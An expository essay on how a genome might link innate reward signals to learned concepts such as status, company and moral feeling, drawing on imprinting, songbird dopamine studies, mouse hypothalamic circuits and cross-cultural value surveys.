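Another of Turner's critics proposed that the genome specifies a concept by examples. In a deliberately silly version, the genome stores ten compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connects to whichever neuron responds most strongly to all ten. For death, the examples might be whatever follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. The examples only have to distinguish death from the brain's other concepts, not settle every borderline case.

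Pope objected that cultures understand death very differently, and that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and is not a long sleep. People could also come to fear death by working out that it would end everything else they care about. The critic answered that some features are common to every culture. A person who believes in ghosts still knows that a dead lion can't bite and that ghosts have trouble with ordinary tasks. Turner's own difficulty was that illness and helplessness are learned concepts too, so the genome would have to locate them first.

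| Proposal | What the genome supplies | What experience supplies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought assessors | Innate signals such as sweetness, and predictors with inputs from much of the cortex | The thoughts that predict each signal | The predictor responds to anything that accompanies the signal |
| Proxy matching | A crude detector and an early period for matching | The concept that replaces the detector | An unusual early environment provides the wrong match |
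| Bodily variables | Targets such as "not hungry", and older circuits that keep to them | Knowledge of what moves the body towards or away from the target | A drug calms the body while the danger remains |
| Specifying by examples | A few compressed cases and a way to compare concepts with them | A concept that fits the cases | Several concepts fit the old cases and differ in new ones |

Turner's main complaint about proxies was that he couldn't think of good ones. He asked, for example, what simple signal would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me". Cannell suggests proxies for other social feelings. For jealousy, he suggests that attraction first fixes a person's attention on somebody, and that innate detectors for gaze, smiles, laughter and touch then pick out the idea that this somebody is attracted to another person. He notes that people get angry at objects but are rarely jealous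 of them, which is what we would expect if jealousy needed a more elaborate match than anger. For kinship, he suggests that the brain uses familiarity, measured by how much of the cortex it devotes to a person. That would explain why siblings raised together seldom feel attracted to each other, while relatives raised apart sometimes do. Cannell fitted these explanations to facts he already knew, so they show only that suitable proxies are conceivable.

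### Chicks and newborn babies

Cannell's best evidence is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to a particular individual and follows it. The genome can't contain a description of the bird's own mother, so according to Cannell it contains a detector for something like a large, persistent, nearby moving thing, which in normal life is nearly always a parent. If a human or a glider takes the mother's place during the first critical period, the chick follows that instead. After that period, the chick follows only the individual it has learned, or a very good imitation.

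Proxy matching predicts these errors, since the chick is easy to fool only while the crude detector is in control. Turner was not persuaded, because a chick can sense a hen's shape and movement and follow her without any concept of motherhood. Another commenter pointed out that a chick that follows a glider fits two explanations. The detector may identify the learned concept of the parent, which then guides the chick's decisions directly. Or the detector may only trigger a reward, and the chick learns to recognise whatever leads to more of it, as shard theory would say.

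Byrnes thinks newborns are drawn to three dark dots on a bright oval because of the superior colliculus, the fast visual centre in the midbrain. In his view, it detects any three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and responds to faces only because they happen to fit that pattern. He argues that the colliculus is too small and its picture too coarse for anything better, and that a genome of about 25,000 genes has little room for sophisticated detectors. If the blob detector serves as a proxy for faces, a baby's preference should start out crude, then narrow to real faces as the cortex learns them. By three months, babies have indeed lost the general preference for top-heavy patterns and kept the one for faces.

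That timing fits Cannell's account, but ordinary practice at looking at faces could produce it too. The studies also measured where babies look, and a baby can look at faces more without caring more about people. The blob detector can't be the whole source of human attachment, because people born blind become attached to others without it. So if innate detectors play a large part in attachment, detectors for voices, smells or touch must be able to play the same role. Byrnes's sketch of the social circuit includes a detector for voices.

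### Learning about hands from things that move

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) uses a computer model to show in more detail how a crude signal could lead to a concept. Babies learn within months to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze, although hands constantly change shape and don't stand out in a scene. The model was given one specific bias, a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image touches a still patch and makes it move or change. The detector compares small squares of the image over time and has no information about hands, bodies or objects.

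The researchers showed the model 30 videos, about 65 minutes in all, of people walking about and handling things. About 65% of the patches the detector picked out contained hands. The researchers also tried three general methods, which looked for eye-catching regions, regions likely to contain an object, and features typical of pictures of people. Fewer than 2% of the patches from each method contained hands.

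The model then used the mover patches as training examples. At first it recognised only hands in the act of grasping. 97% of its detections were correct, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos. To find more, it followed each hand for up to two seconds, which supplied pictures of the same hand in other shapes, and it learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. It used familiar positions to learn new shapes and familiar shapes to learn new positions. After three passes through the videos, the model did nearly as well as one trained on hands labelled by people.

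The model also learned to judge gaze direction from the same signal. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so whenever the detector registered a contact, the model stored a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the object. To estimate where a new face was looking, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar pictures. The researchers trained it on seven films and tested it on an eighth that showed a different person, repeating this until each film had been the test. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers, although the researchers had left out some pictures, including those that both observers misjudged badly.

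The model therefore learned a concept that wasn't built in and was hard to learn from the images alone. This answers part of Turner's challenge, since a signal close to the senses was enough to pick out something as variable as a hand. But the result doesn't show that babies learn this way. The model also relied on a ready-made face detector, and Ullman and colleagues leave open whether babies inherit the sensitivity to movers or learn it early. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* compares babies with an earlier robot model and suggests that a simple learning mechanism with well-structured input may be enough for gaze following. Recognising hands is also far from caring about the people they belong to.

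The model predicts that young monkeys could make a mistake like the chick's. If they regularly saw a mechanical device moving objects, the parts of their brains that represent hands might come to represent the device as well.

### A songbird's memory of its tutor

Each young male zebra finch learns to sing by copying a particular adult, his tutor, so the genome can't specify the song he has to match. He memorises it by about 35 days of age, then practises until his own song becomes fixed at around 90 days. No food or other outside reward depends on how well he sings. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which young males practised alone in soundproof rooms while researchers tracked chemical signals in their brains. Dopamine levels rose and fell with the quality of each attempt.

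Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, worked out in detail what the signal measures. They raised six males with their parents for about 47 days, then isolated them and implanted a fluorescent dopamine sensor and an optical fibre in Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that birds use for singing. From day 61 to day 100 they recorded 25 syllables and the dopamine that accompanied each one. They described every attempt at a syllable with 124 acoustic measurements and calculated how far it was from the bird's adult version.

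An attempt counted as good if it came closer to that final version than the previous 11 attempts had on average. The researchers compared the best and worst tenths of each day's attempts. Dopamine rose after the best attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst for all 25. The signal behaved like a reward prediction error:

dopamine response ≈ quality of this attempt − quality expected from recent attempts

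If recent attempts at the song averaged 0.6 on some scale of quality, an attempt at 0.7 would raise dopamine, but some weeks later, when the average had reached 0.8, the same 0.7 would lower it. Over the next several hundred attempts, the song tended to shift towards the versions that had brought more dopamine.

This measured closeness to the bird's own adult song, not to the tutor's. The two should be similar, since the young bird is copying the tutor, but the experiment is less direct evidence that birds match their song to a memory of the tutor's than popular accounts suggest. The researchers did find that when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that contained the element brought more dopamine. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds*, compared young birds' attempts with the tutor's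 syllables directly. In a region of the bird's cortex-like tissue, some neurons fired more as an attempt got closer to the tutor's version, and others fired less.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps cause the learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches whose Area X had lost its dopamine copied their tutors poorly. The dopamine signal also shifts with practice, much as the prediction error shifts from food to a light that predicts it. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* finds a burst of dopamine at the start of the song in birds about 89 days old, but not at 70 days.

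An innate signal also seems to help determine which sounds the bird memorises. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes experiments in which young finches copied a live tutor's song but not a song from a loudspeaker. Only the live tutor caused neurons in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region, to release dopamine into an area that controls song; even a recording of the bird's own recent tutor did not. When the researchers used light to stimulate this pathway while a loudspeaker played the song, the young birds learned it, and drugs that block dopamine weakened the effect.

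A finch's genome appears to supply one signal that marks a sound as worth copying and another that scores his attempts to copy it, while experience supplies the song. This is the best evidence here that a fixed system can generate rewards from a learned standard. How far it counts against Turner depends on where the bird stores the song. Zebra finches have brain regions devoted to singing, so the genome may specify where the memory is stored and where the scoring circuit connects, though Kasdin and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the finch's brain stores the template or makes the comparison. Nobody has found a comparable region reserved for a person's idea of loyalty, so the finch's system may not show how a fixed circuit could act on that kind of concept.

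### The dispute over status

Social status is a difficult case for Turner, because the things that confer it have so little in common. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* gives money, technical skill, citation counts and military success as examples. People learn which of these matter around them and may spend decades on careers that no ancestor could have imagined. The essay presents status as a counterexample to the claim, sometimes made, that evolution could only make people want things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar.

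The author contrasts status with sexual attraction. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't usually find her less attractive, which suggests that evolution gave him a liking for certain looks rather than a desire for fertility itself. Nobody can list the sights and sounds that mark status in the same way, since people compete for it even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

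Byrnes thinks people learn the concept from feelings. His Approval Reward starts in face-to-face encounters, and the learned predictors then extend it to similar situations, such as praise from a stranger online. The system works because one concept, "happy", covers both your own happiness and other people's, so the innate circuits that respond to your happiness can also respond to your thoughts about theirs. Reproductive success has no such overlap, and Byrnes doubts that evolution could have made people want it the same way.

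Cannell goes further and denies that the drive for status is innate. He argues that babies have a general drive to control whatever affects them. This leads them to learn to control their limbs, but they soon discover that what their parents think and feel affects them just as much, so they come to want to be well thought of. A common objection is that people within a single culture differ in how much they care about status for its own sake. If everybody had merely learned that status is useful, one would expect them to care about it more equally. But people might also care about it unequally because their general drive for control varies in strength, or because status has done more for some than for others.

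Some critics questioned whether status is a single concept that evolution could have installed. People may instead inherit a mixture of social desires and have later called whatever those desires led them to pursue "status". The essay had raised this worry too, comparing it to drawing a target around an arrow that has already landed. One reader observed that grooming is a sign of rank in some primates, and that learning this had not made him want to be groomed. Someone who desired status in general might be expected to feel at least a slight pull.

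Another reader pointed out that the essay had combined several separate claims. People clearly use their understanding of the world and long-term plans to pursue status. It is much less clear whether all their status-seeking serves one purpose. No one has defined status independently of what people pursue, so we can't check how accurately their desires track it.

Byrnes expects the desire for approval and the pursuit of status to diverge in some circumstances, and he mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital companions. A companion's admiration should matter little to someone who wants status itself, because nobody else listens to the program, but it might matter a great deal to someone who wants to feel admired, even if they know it doesn't raise their status.

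## How specific the hardwired signals are

Thought assessors and proxy matching can connect learned concepts only to signals the genome supplies. Pope and Turner think a few crude signals are enough, such as sweetness when hungry and perhaps a smile detector. Byrnes expects many more, including some that make people want company and admiration. Neuroscientists can compare these views by examining what the hypothalamus and brainstem contain and how animals behave when experimenters switch particular cells there on or off.

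### Thousands of cell types, mostly deep in the brain

In December 2023 two teams published atlases of the cells in the adult mouse brain. Each team measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouped cells with similar gene activity into clusters, which serve as candidate cell types. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice into 4,998 clusters, dividing each cluster further as long as at least three genes distinguished its parts. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters. In both atlases, 97 or 98% of the clusters consisted of neurons.

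Yao and colleagues then grouped the neurons by similarity. Excitatory neurons make the cells they contact more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely.

| Group of neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus and smell areas: excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum, pallidum and nearby areas: inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and the neighbouring extended amygdala | 1,404 |
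| Thalamus and a small region above it: excitatory | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, plus cells that release dopamine or serotonin | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory | 1,040 |

The rows add up to 5,591, more than the 5,205 neuronal clusters in the atlas, because some clusters belong to two groups. Even with this overlap, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contained the most types, although the cortex and related structures take up 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major region and the team examined far more cells there. Langlieb and colleagues counted how many types it took to account for 95% of the mapped tissue in each small structure. They found the most variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

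A genome of about 25,000 genes can distinguish thousands of cell types using relatively few of them, because genes can label cells in combination. Langlieb and colleagues typically needed only three genes to pick out a type. Yao and colleagues found that 534 genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, were enough to assign a cell to the right one of 338 broader categories 94% of the time. There are about 25 million ways to choose three genes from 534. Connecting each type to the right partners takes further instructions, which the atlases don't measure.

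### Copying cells and inventing new ones

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the Langlieb atlas, use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain why the variety lies so deep. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that the number of cell types in a region follows a power law:

T = c × N^k

T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons, c is a constant and k sets how fast T grows with N. If k were 0.1, a region with a thousand times as many neurons would have only twice as many types, so nearly all the extra neurons would be copies. If k were 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have sixteen times as many types. Chen and Macosko argue that k is below 1 in the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, and above 1 in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum.

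They attribute the difference to the regions' different jobs. The cortex runs much the same learning procedure everywhere, and experience determines whether a patch of it handles faces or music. To learn more, an animal needs more of the same cells. The cortex in the human line doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's within about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more.

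Each reflex needs its own circuitry. The swallowing circuit, for example, must contract dozens of head muscles in the right order while adjusting for breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and for what is in the mouth and stomach. None of this helps with vomiting or shivering, so evolution adds specialized circuits to the steering subsystem one at a time. Chen and Macosko think it often does so by producing new cell types.

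Yao and colleagues interpret the same pattern differently. They suggest that the deep regions have many dedicated cell types because those regions perform ancient survival functions, and that these types have changed little during evolution. In their view, the upper regions, including the cortex, have expanded and diversified quickly. Chen and Macosko argue that the deep regions are still gaining types, and cite evidence of new ones in the midbrain.

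This disagreement bears on where human values come from. If the deep cell types are old and stable, people probably share most of their hardwired signals with mice, and what is distinctive about human motivation must come largely from a bigger learner and its culture, much as Pope and Turner suppose. If new types keep appearing, people may have signals that no mouse has, and experiments on mice would miss them. The scaling argument can't settle this, because it relies heavily on comparing regions within the mouse brain, which is only indirect evidence of how those regions evolved. It also isn't an independent check on Byrnes's view, because Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the two-subsystem idea and helping with the paper.

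### Why a count of cell types is not a count of rewards

The main reason for caution about these numbers is that many specialised neurons don't teach the animal what to want. Those used in swallowing control muscles, as do many of the cells that regulate breathing and heartbeat. A brain could therefore have thousands of deep cell types and only a few dozen primary rewards.

The number of cell types is uncertain. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. Chen and Macosko describe the cells of the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that clusters from deep brain regions differ from one another in fewer genes than clusters in the cortex do. When cells differ only gradually, the number of clusters depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. Langlieb and colleagues add that some clusters may be temporary states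 of the same cell, which depend on the time of day or the animal's experience.

The fruit fly provides more direct evidence about the number of teaching signals. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone points out that the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. So even a small brain can use different signals to train its different parts. This makes a single all-purpose reward less likely, though it doesn't show how many of the signals are innate rewards in people.

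Chen and Macosko also list groups of cells that produce thirst, the urge to breathe, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation when experimenters stimulate them in rodents. Some of these cells are outside the steering subsystem. The work they cite on breathing, for example, concerns sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, which carry signals from the organs to the brainstem. Still, experimenters have found separate cells for separate needs, and of these, the need for company bears most on human values.

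### A need for company

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard looked for a need for company in mice that works like hunger, growing with deprivation and fading once satisfied. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, took adult mouse sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. Isolated mice also preferred a group of three to a single mouse and became less interested in strangers.

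The researchers used a miniature microscope that detects active neurons to watch the medial preoptic nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus. One set of cells was active while a mouse was alone and quickly quietened when company arrived, and another set did the opposite. Food, pups and unfamiliar females did not produce the same pattern. The researchers then switched each set on or off with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light.

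| | Isolation cells | Reunion cells |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on | Mice that already had company sought more contact | Mice that had been alone sought less contact |
| Switched off | Mice that had been alone sought less contact | No increase in contact |
| A chamber where the light switched the cells on | Mice avoided it | Mice preferred it |

The last row is the most relevant to reward. Mice behave as if the isolation cells make them feel bad and the reunion cells make them feel good, as a primary reward for company would require. The reunion cells also connect to a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, and dopamine rose in part of the striatum when the mice met. However, the chamber test measured where mice chose to be while the light was active, so it is weaker evidence that the signal teaches them lasting preferences.

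The isolation cells can affect appetite as well as contribute to a negative reward. When the researchers stimulated only the branches that run to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states, mice avoided the place where this happened but ate and socialised as usual. When they stimulated only the branches to another part of the hypothalamus, mice ate less but did not avoid the place. This is another reason not to match cell types to rewards one for one.

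The circuit is specific, but it detects company crudely. Mice on either side of a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, but after three days they sought contact about as eagerly as mice that had been completely alone. Touch mattered more. Isolated mice sought less contact with other mice after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while a bare tunnel made no difference. In a separate recording, the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation cells and excited about 35% of the reunion cells. The genome seems to provide a specific need for company, but the touch of cloth can partly satisfy it.

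Byrnes can cite the study's dedicated cells for a social need as support, while Pope and Turner can cite a trigger about as simple as their smile detector. The study also gives an animal example of Byrnes's idea that individuals inherit different reward functions. Of six mouse strains tested, some barely reacted to isolation while others reacted strongly. Two strains compared closely had similar numbers of isolation cells after three days alone, but the cells were more active in the strain that sought more contact.

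### Mating with a ball

Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, found a similar combination of a specific drive and a crude trigger. They used light to activate certain hypothalamic cells in male mice. The mice sang, as males do when courting, even when they were alone. They also mounted females, other males, a toy mouse and a ball.

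Touch triggered the mounting. It continued in the dark and after the researchers cut off the mice's whiskers, but numbing the face stopped it. The drive also had to be active at the moment of contact. If the light that activated it went off while a mouse was still approaching the object, the mouse did not mount.

The researchers then searched for the place where the drive and the touch come together. They recorded 2,300 neurons in nine regions of the midbrain and thalamus. In one small area of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons fired much more when the drive and the touch came together than for either alone, against roughly 5 to 15% in the other regions. Most of these neurons were superadditive:

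response to drive and touch together > response to drive alone + response to touch alone

Suppose a neuron fires 2 extra times a second for the drive alone and 6 for the touch alone. If it simply added them, it would fire 8 extra times a second with both present, but a superadditive neuron might fire 20. The neurons responded much the same way to a ball as to an anaesthetised female, so the information that a touch is sexual must come from the animal's internal state.

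This explains how evolution can build a specialised motive without a specialised detector. In a mouse's natural surroundings, a warm object that a sexually aroused male bumps into is usually another mouse. Byrnes's rule for laughter also combines simple signals that mean little by themselves. But Salay and colleagues measured what the circuit makes a mouse do immediately. Their results are good evidence of a hardwired drive and don't show whether the circuit also trains what the mouse will want later.

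### Wanting salt for the first time

The salt experiment that Byrnes cites in support of thought assessors shows more directly how an innate signal can change the value of a learned cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to associate a metal lever with a disgustingly salty taste. Once the rats were short of sodium, they approached and gnawed the lever they had learned to avoid.

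Simple temporal difference learning can't explain this. If the salty taste gave a reward of r = −1, the lever's stored value might have fallen to about −0.9, and it should have stayed there until the rats tasted the salt again.

The result makes sense if the rats had learned what the lever predicts and worked out its value on the spot:

value of the lever = expectation of salt × worth of salt to the body now

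If a rat's expectation of salt from a lever is 0.9 and salt is worth −1 to it when it has enough sodium, the lever is worth −0.9. If salt becomes worth +1 when the rat lacks sodium, the lever becomes worth +0.9 without new learning, because the expectation has not changed. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives a more formal version, in which the state of the body changes how strongly a familiar cue attracts the animal.

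The rats also could not have learned from earlier experience that salt was the remedy. Laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty. The link between the shortage and the taste must therefore be largely innate and specific to sodium, however the rats worked out the lever's value. Shard theory can include such a rule, since the reward from juice in its own example already depends on hunger, but it has more trouble explaining why the rats approached a lever that had never been followed by a reward.

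Dopamine is an incomplete guide to which rewards are hardwired, because the signal need not act through the usual dopamine pathway. The 2019 rodent study *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded to salt according to how much sodium the animal had. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum important for motivation, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. Shutting down the nucleus accumbens reduced their motivation to get it.

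Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, offer a reason for having many such signals. They describe the hypothalamus as a set of separate circuits, each hardwired for one goal such as feeding, drinking or mating, while the cortex and striatum learn more flexible goals that serve these drives. Each goal is an imperfect stand-in for reproductive success, and the goals work better in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction. The mouse results suggest that the circuits are less separate than this, since isolation also suppresses appetite. But competition between drives would help explain why people who strongly like sugar usually care about other things too.

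### Electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus

The nearest evidence for human emotions comes from electrical stimulation. Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported in 2022 that stimulating the human hypothalamus brought on complex negative emotions. Chen and Macosko cite this as a case of shame, along with reports of despair, extreme generosity and déjà vu in other people stimulated in the hypothalamus or midbrain.

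Shame stands out on that list because it seems to depend on what others think of you. If electrically stimulating the hypothalamus can cause shame, the region does more than manage hunger and body temperature. Byrnes's theory would predict this, but it would be surprising if the only innate signals were a few bodily ones.

The evidence is still hard to interpret. Electric current affects nerve fibres passing through an area as well as the cells that belong there, so the feeling may originate elsewhere. Adults have also spent decades learning what shame is, so stimulation might produce general distress that the cortex then interprets as shame, and we couldn't tell the difference from the person's description. Stimulation can also evoke déjà vu, which is an unlikely candidate for an innate drive, so evoking a state doesn't show that it is hardwired at the stimulated spot.

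### From mice to moral feeling

Some of the mouse results probably carry over to people. According to Chen and Macosko, the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had a hypothalamus, and people, like rats, need salt, water and food. A hardwired need for company is also plausible in a species whose infants die without care. But the details may differ even among mice. Liu and colleagues tested only females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet other mice. A strain that reacts strongly to isolation preferred the cloth tunnel, but one that reacts moderately did not. Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters that came mostly or entirely from one sex, mainly in deep regions, so the social circuits of males may differ too.

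Human loneliness also depends on more than touch. A phone call from a daughter can relieve it, while a train full of strangers may not. If people have a version of the mouse circuit, it must receive information from learned concepts such as "my daughter", through thought assessors or something similar. The mouse experiments did not test for such a connection.

Moral feelings are further removed from these hardwired signals. A mouse that seeks its sister after five days alone wants contact, and a cloth tunnel can partly satisfy that want. Compassion is concern for how the sister is doing, and guilt over a broken promise requires the idea of a promise. Chen and Macosko include compassion among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, but none of the rodent cell groups they list produces it. Marblestone cites both the isolation and mating circuits in support of Byrnes's theory but describes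 the theory as "far from validated in its details".

An innate need for company would give a child a reason to care about the people around her, because they could provide or withhold that company. Pope and Turner could accept such a need as one more simple reward and attribute the rest to learning. Byrnes believes that compassion and the desire for approval require a dedicated circuit, but experimenters have not yet identified one in any animal.

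## How predictable human values are

An innate need for company wouldn't determine which people a child came to love or which of their customs she adopted. Anyone who claims that human values are predictable therefore has to specify whether they mean the kinds of things people value or the particular objects. Knowing only that a stranger is human, you could safely bet that she cares about some of her relatives and about what certain people think of her. You would do much worse at guessing her creed or her football team. Christianity, the largest religion, has less than a third of the world's people, so guessing it would be wrong more often than right.

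Knowing where a person grew up and what her parents believed makes it much easier to guess her religion. Upbringing therefore explains much of why the particular things people value are predictable. The claim that hardwired signals make learned values predictable, even across very different upbringings, is plausible only for the kinds of things people value.

### Rankings of values in 63 nations

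The largest body of evidence on the kinds of things people value comes from questionnaires. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a survey in which people rated values such as honesty, wealth and social justice as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They grouped the answers into ten types. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54 nations.

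Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to, ranked first in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers) came next, and power came last. To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations in its set, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The median correlation was 0.92 for the 13 national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Squaring 0.92 gives about 0.85, so the common pattern accounted for roughly 85% of the variation among a typical nation's ten averages.

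The exceptions were mostly in Africa. Students in six African nations had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the common pattern but 0.94 with one another. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Some of the difference from the common pattern probably comes from a questionnaire that worked poorly in a few samples, but the African ranking was consistent. Even if people in Ghana and Finland inherit much the same reward circuitry, circumstances can change which values they put first.

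Averages can also hide much disagreement among individuals, and one questionnaire might mislead. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three datasets that measured values differently, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. Only conformity looked like a good marker of shared national culture. Translation also seems to be a manageable problem. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a newer questionnaire in 32 languages on 53,472 people, and it reliably measured 15 of its 19 values in the vast majority of groups.

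A harder problem is that people may not value what they say they value. They rate power lowest, which is difficult to reconcile with how hard they compete for it. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings predict behaviour such as voting and choice of medical specialty. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves flatteringly did not give values higher ratings. Still, asking people about their guiding principles prompts them to report what they endorse, which may differ from what they find most rewarding.

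### Cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists' field reports offer evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched an archive of such reports on 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, for judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and found 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property.

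| Behaviour | Societies with a record of people judging it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% |

The low figures don't mean that people in the remaining societies disapproved. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to yield more of the seven values, so some gaps reflect thin records. The figure for dividing resources is low partly because Curry and colleagues left out general praise for sharing. Alfano, Cheong and Curry later analysed the language of reports on 256 societies by computer, and again found most of the seven values in most societies (*Moral universals*, 2024).

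The method made approval easy to find, which makes the near-unanimity less impressive. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Their examples of respecting property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that admired raids on its neighbours could still count as respecting property.

The study also shows that people can share a kind of value and still disagree about what it requires. Respect for property was nearly universal, but societies differed over whether women, children or only chiefs could own things, and over whether people could own land or one another. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others put the group first, but they couldn't measure such rankings. In a comment published with the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in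 which one player did three times as much work as another for a joint payment. Both players valued fairness, but each thought the division that paid them more was fairer. The harder worker favoured dividing the money in proportion to the work, while the other player favoured equal shares.

### Shared problems or shared signals

People everywhere might also agree because they face the same problems. Any group that stores food has to deal with theft, and any group with children has to get somebody to look after them. Curry and colleagues set out to test the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring obstacles to cooperation. The theory identifies these obstacles using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. People could inherit a solution, invent it or copy it from their neighbours.

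The psychologist Paul Bloom complained in another comment that the theory doesn't specify which parts of morality are innate and which are learned. Curry and colleagues replied that innate machinery is an additional hypothesis, from which they would predict, for example, that each moral domain is moderately heritable. The survey of 60 societies therefore doesn't test whether innate rewards cause the agreement among them.

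Schwartz and Bardi similarly explain why people rank benevolence first and power last. They think a group most needs cooperation among its closest members, then productive work, and then enough personal gratification to keep people from withdrawing their effort. Parents and leaders encourage values that serve these needs and discourage those that threaten them. Schwartz and Bardi also attribute the pattern to human nature, because most people would resist values that clashed with it.

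This objection is strong against social rewards but weaker against innate rewards in general. Stealing food is a problem only because people want food, and a cold night is a problem only because cold feels bad. A few bodily rewards and a good general learner might be enough to produce the shared values once people live together, much as Pope and Turner suppose. To find out whether social signals add anything, researchers have to study people whose signals differ but whose surroundings are similar, or the reverse.

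### When a signal is missing or weak

Some people are born unable to feel pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes three families in northern Pakistan with otherwise healthy members who had this condition. Each affected person had inherited two faulty copies of SCN9A, the gene for a channel that pain-sensing neurons need to signal. HealthDay's *Rare gene mutation removes all ability to feel pain* describes the boy who first drew the researchers' attention, a ten-year-old street performer who walked on hot coals and put knives through his arms. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, children who can't feel pain accumulate fractures, burns and bites to their own tongue and fingers, which shorten their lives.

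Children born unable to feel pain grow up among people who can feel it and can warn them about fire. Their injuries suggest that warnings are a poor substitute for the pain signal. In temporal difference learning, a burn brings them no negative reward, so the sight of hot coals doesn't acquire a negative value from the burn. This is good evidence that an innate signal makes one kind of value, care for one's own body, much more dependable. The comparison with other children is imperfect, since many patients also lack a sense of smell.

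The condition is less informative about concern for others. *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes these patients' responses to other people's pain as blunted, whereas *Pain suffering and the self* emphasises that they still feel distress at images of bodily damage. An article by the British Psychological Society suggests how both descriptions could be right. In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, people who could feel pain seemed to simulate the pain they saw in video clips in a more bodily way than the patients did. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in brain regions that help people take another person's perspective, so the patients may come to feel concern for others in a different way. They have also known fear, grief and other kinds of distress, so their concern might draw on other innate signals.

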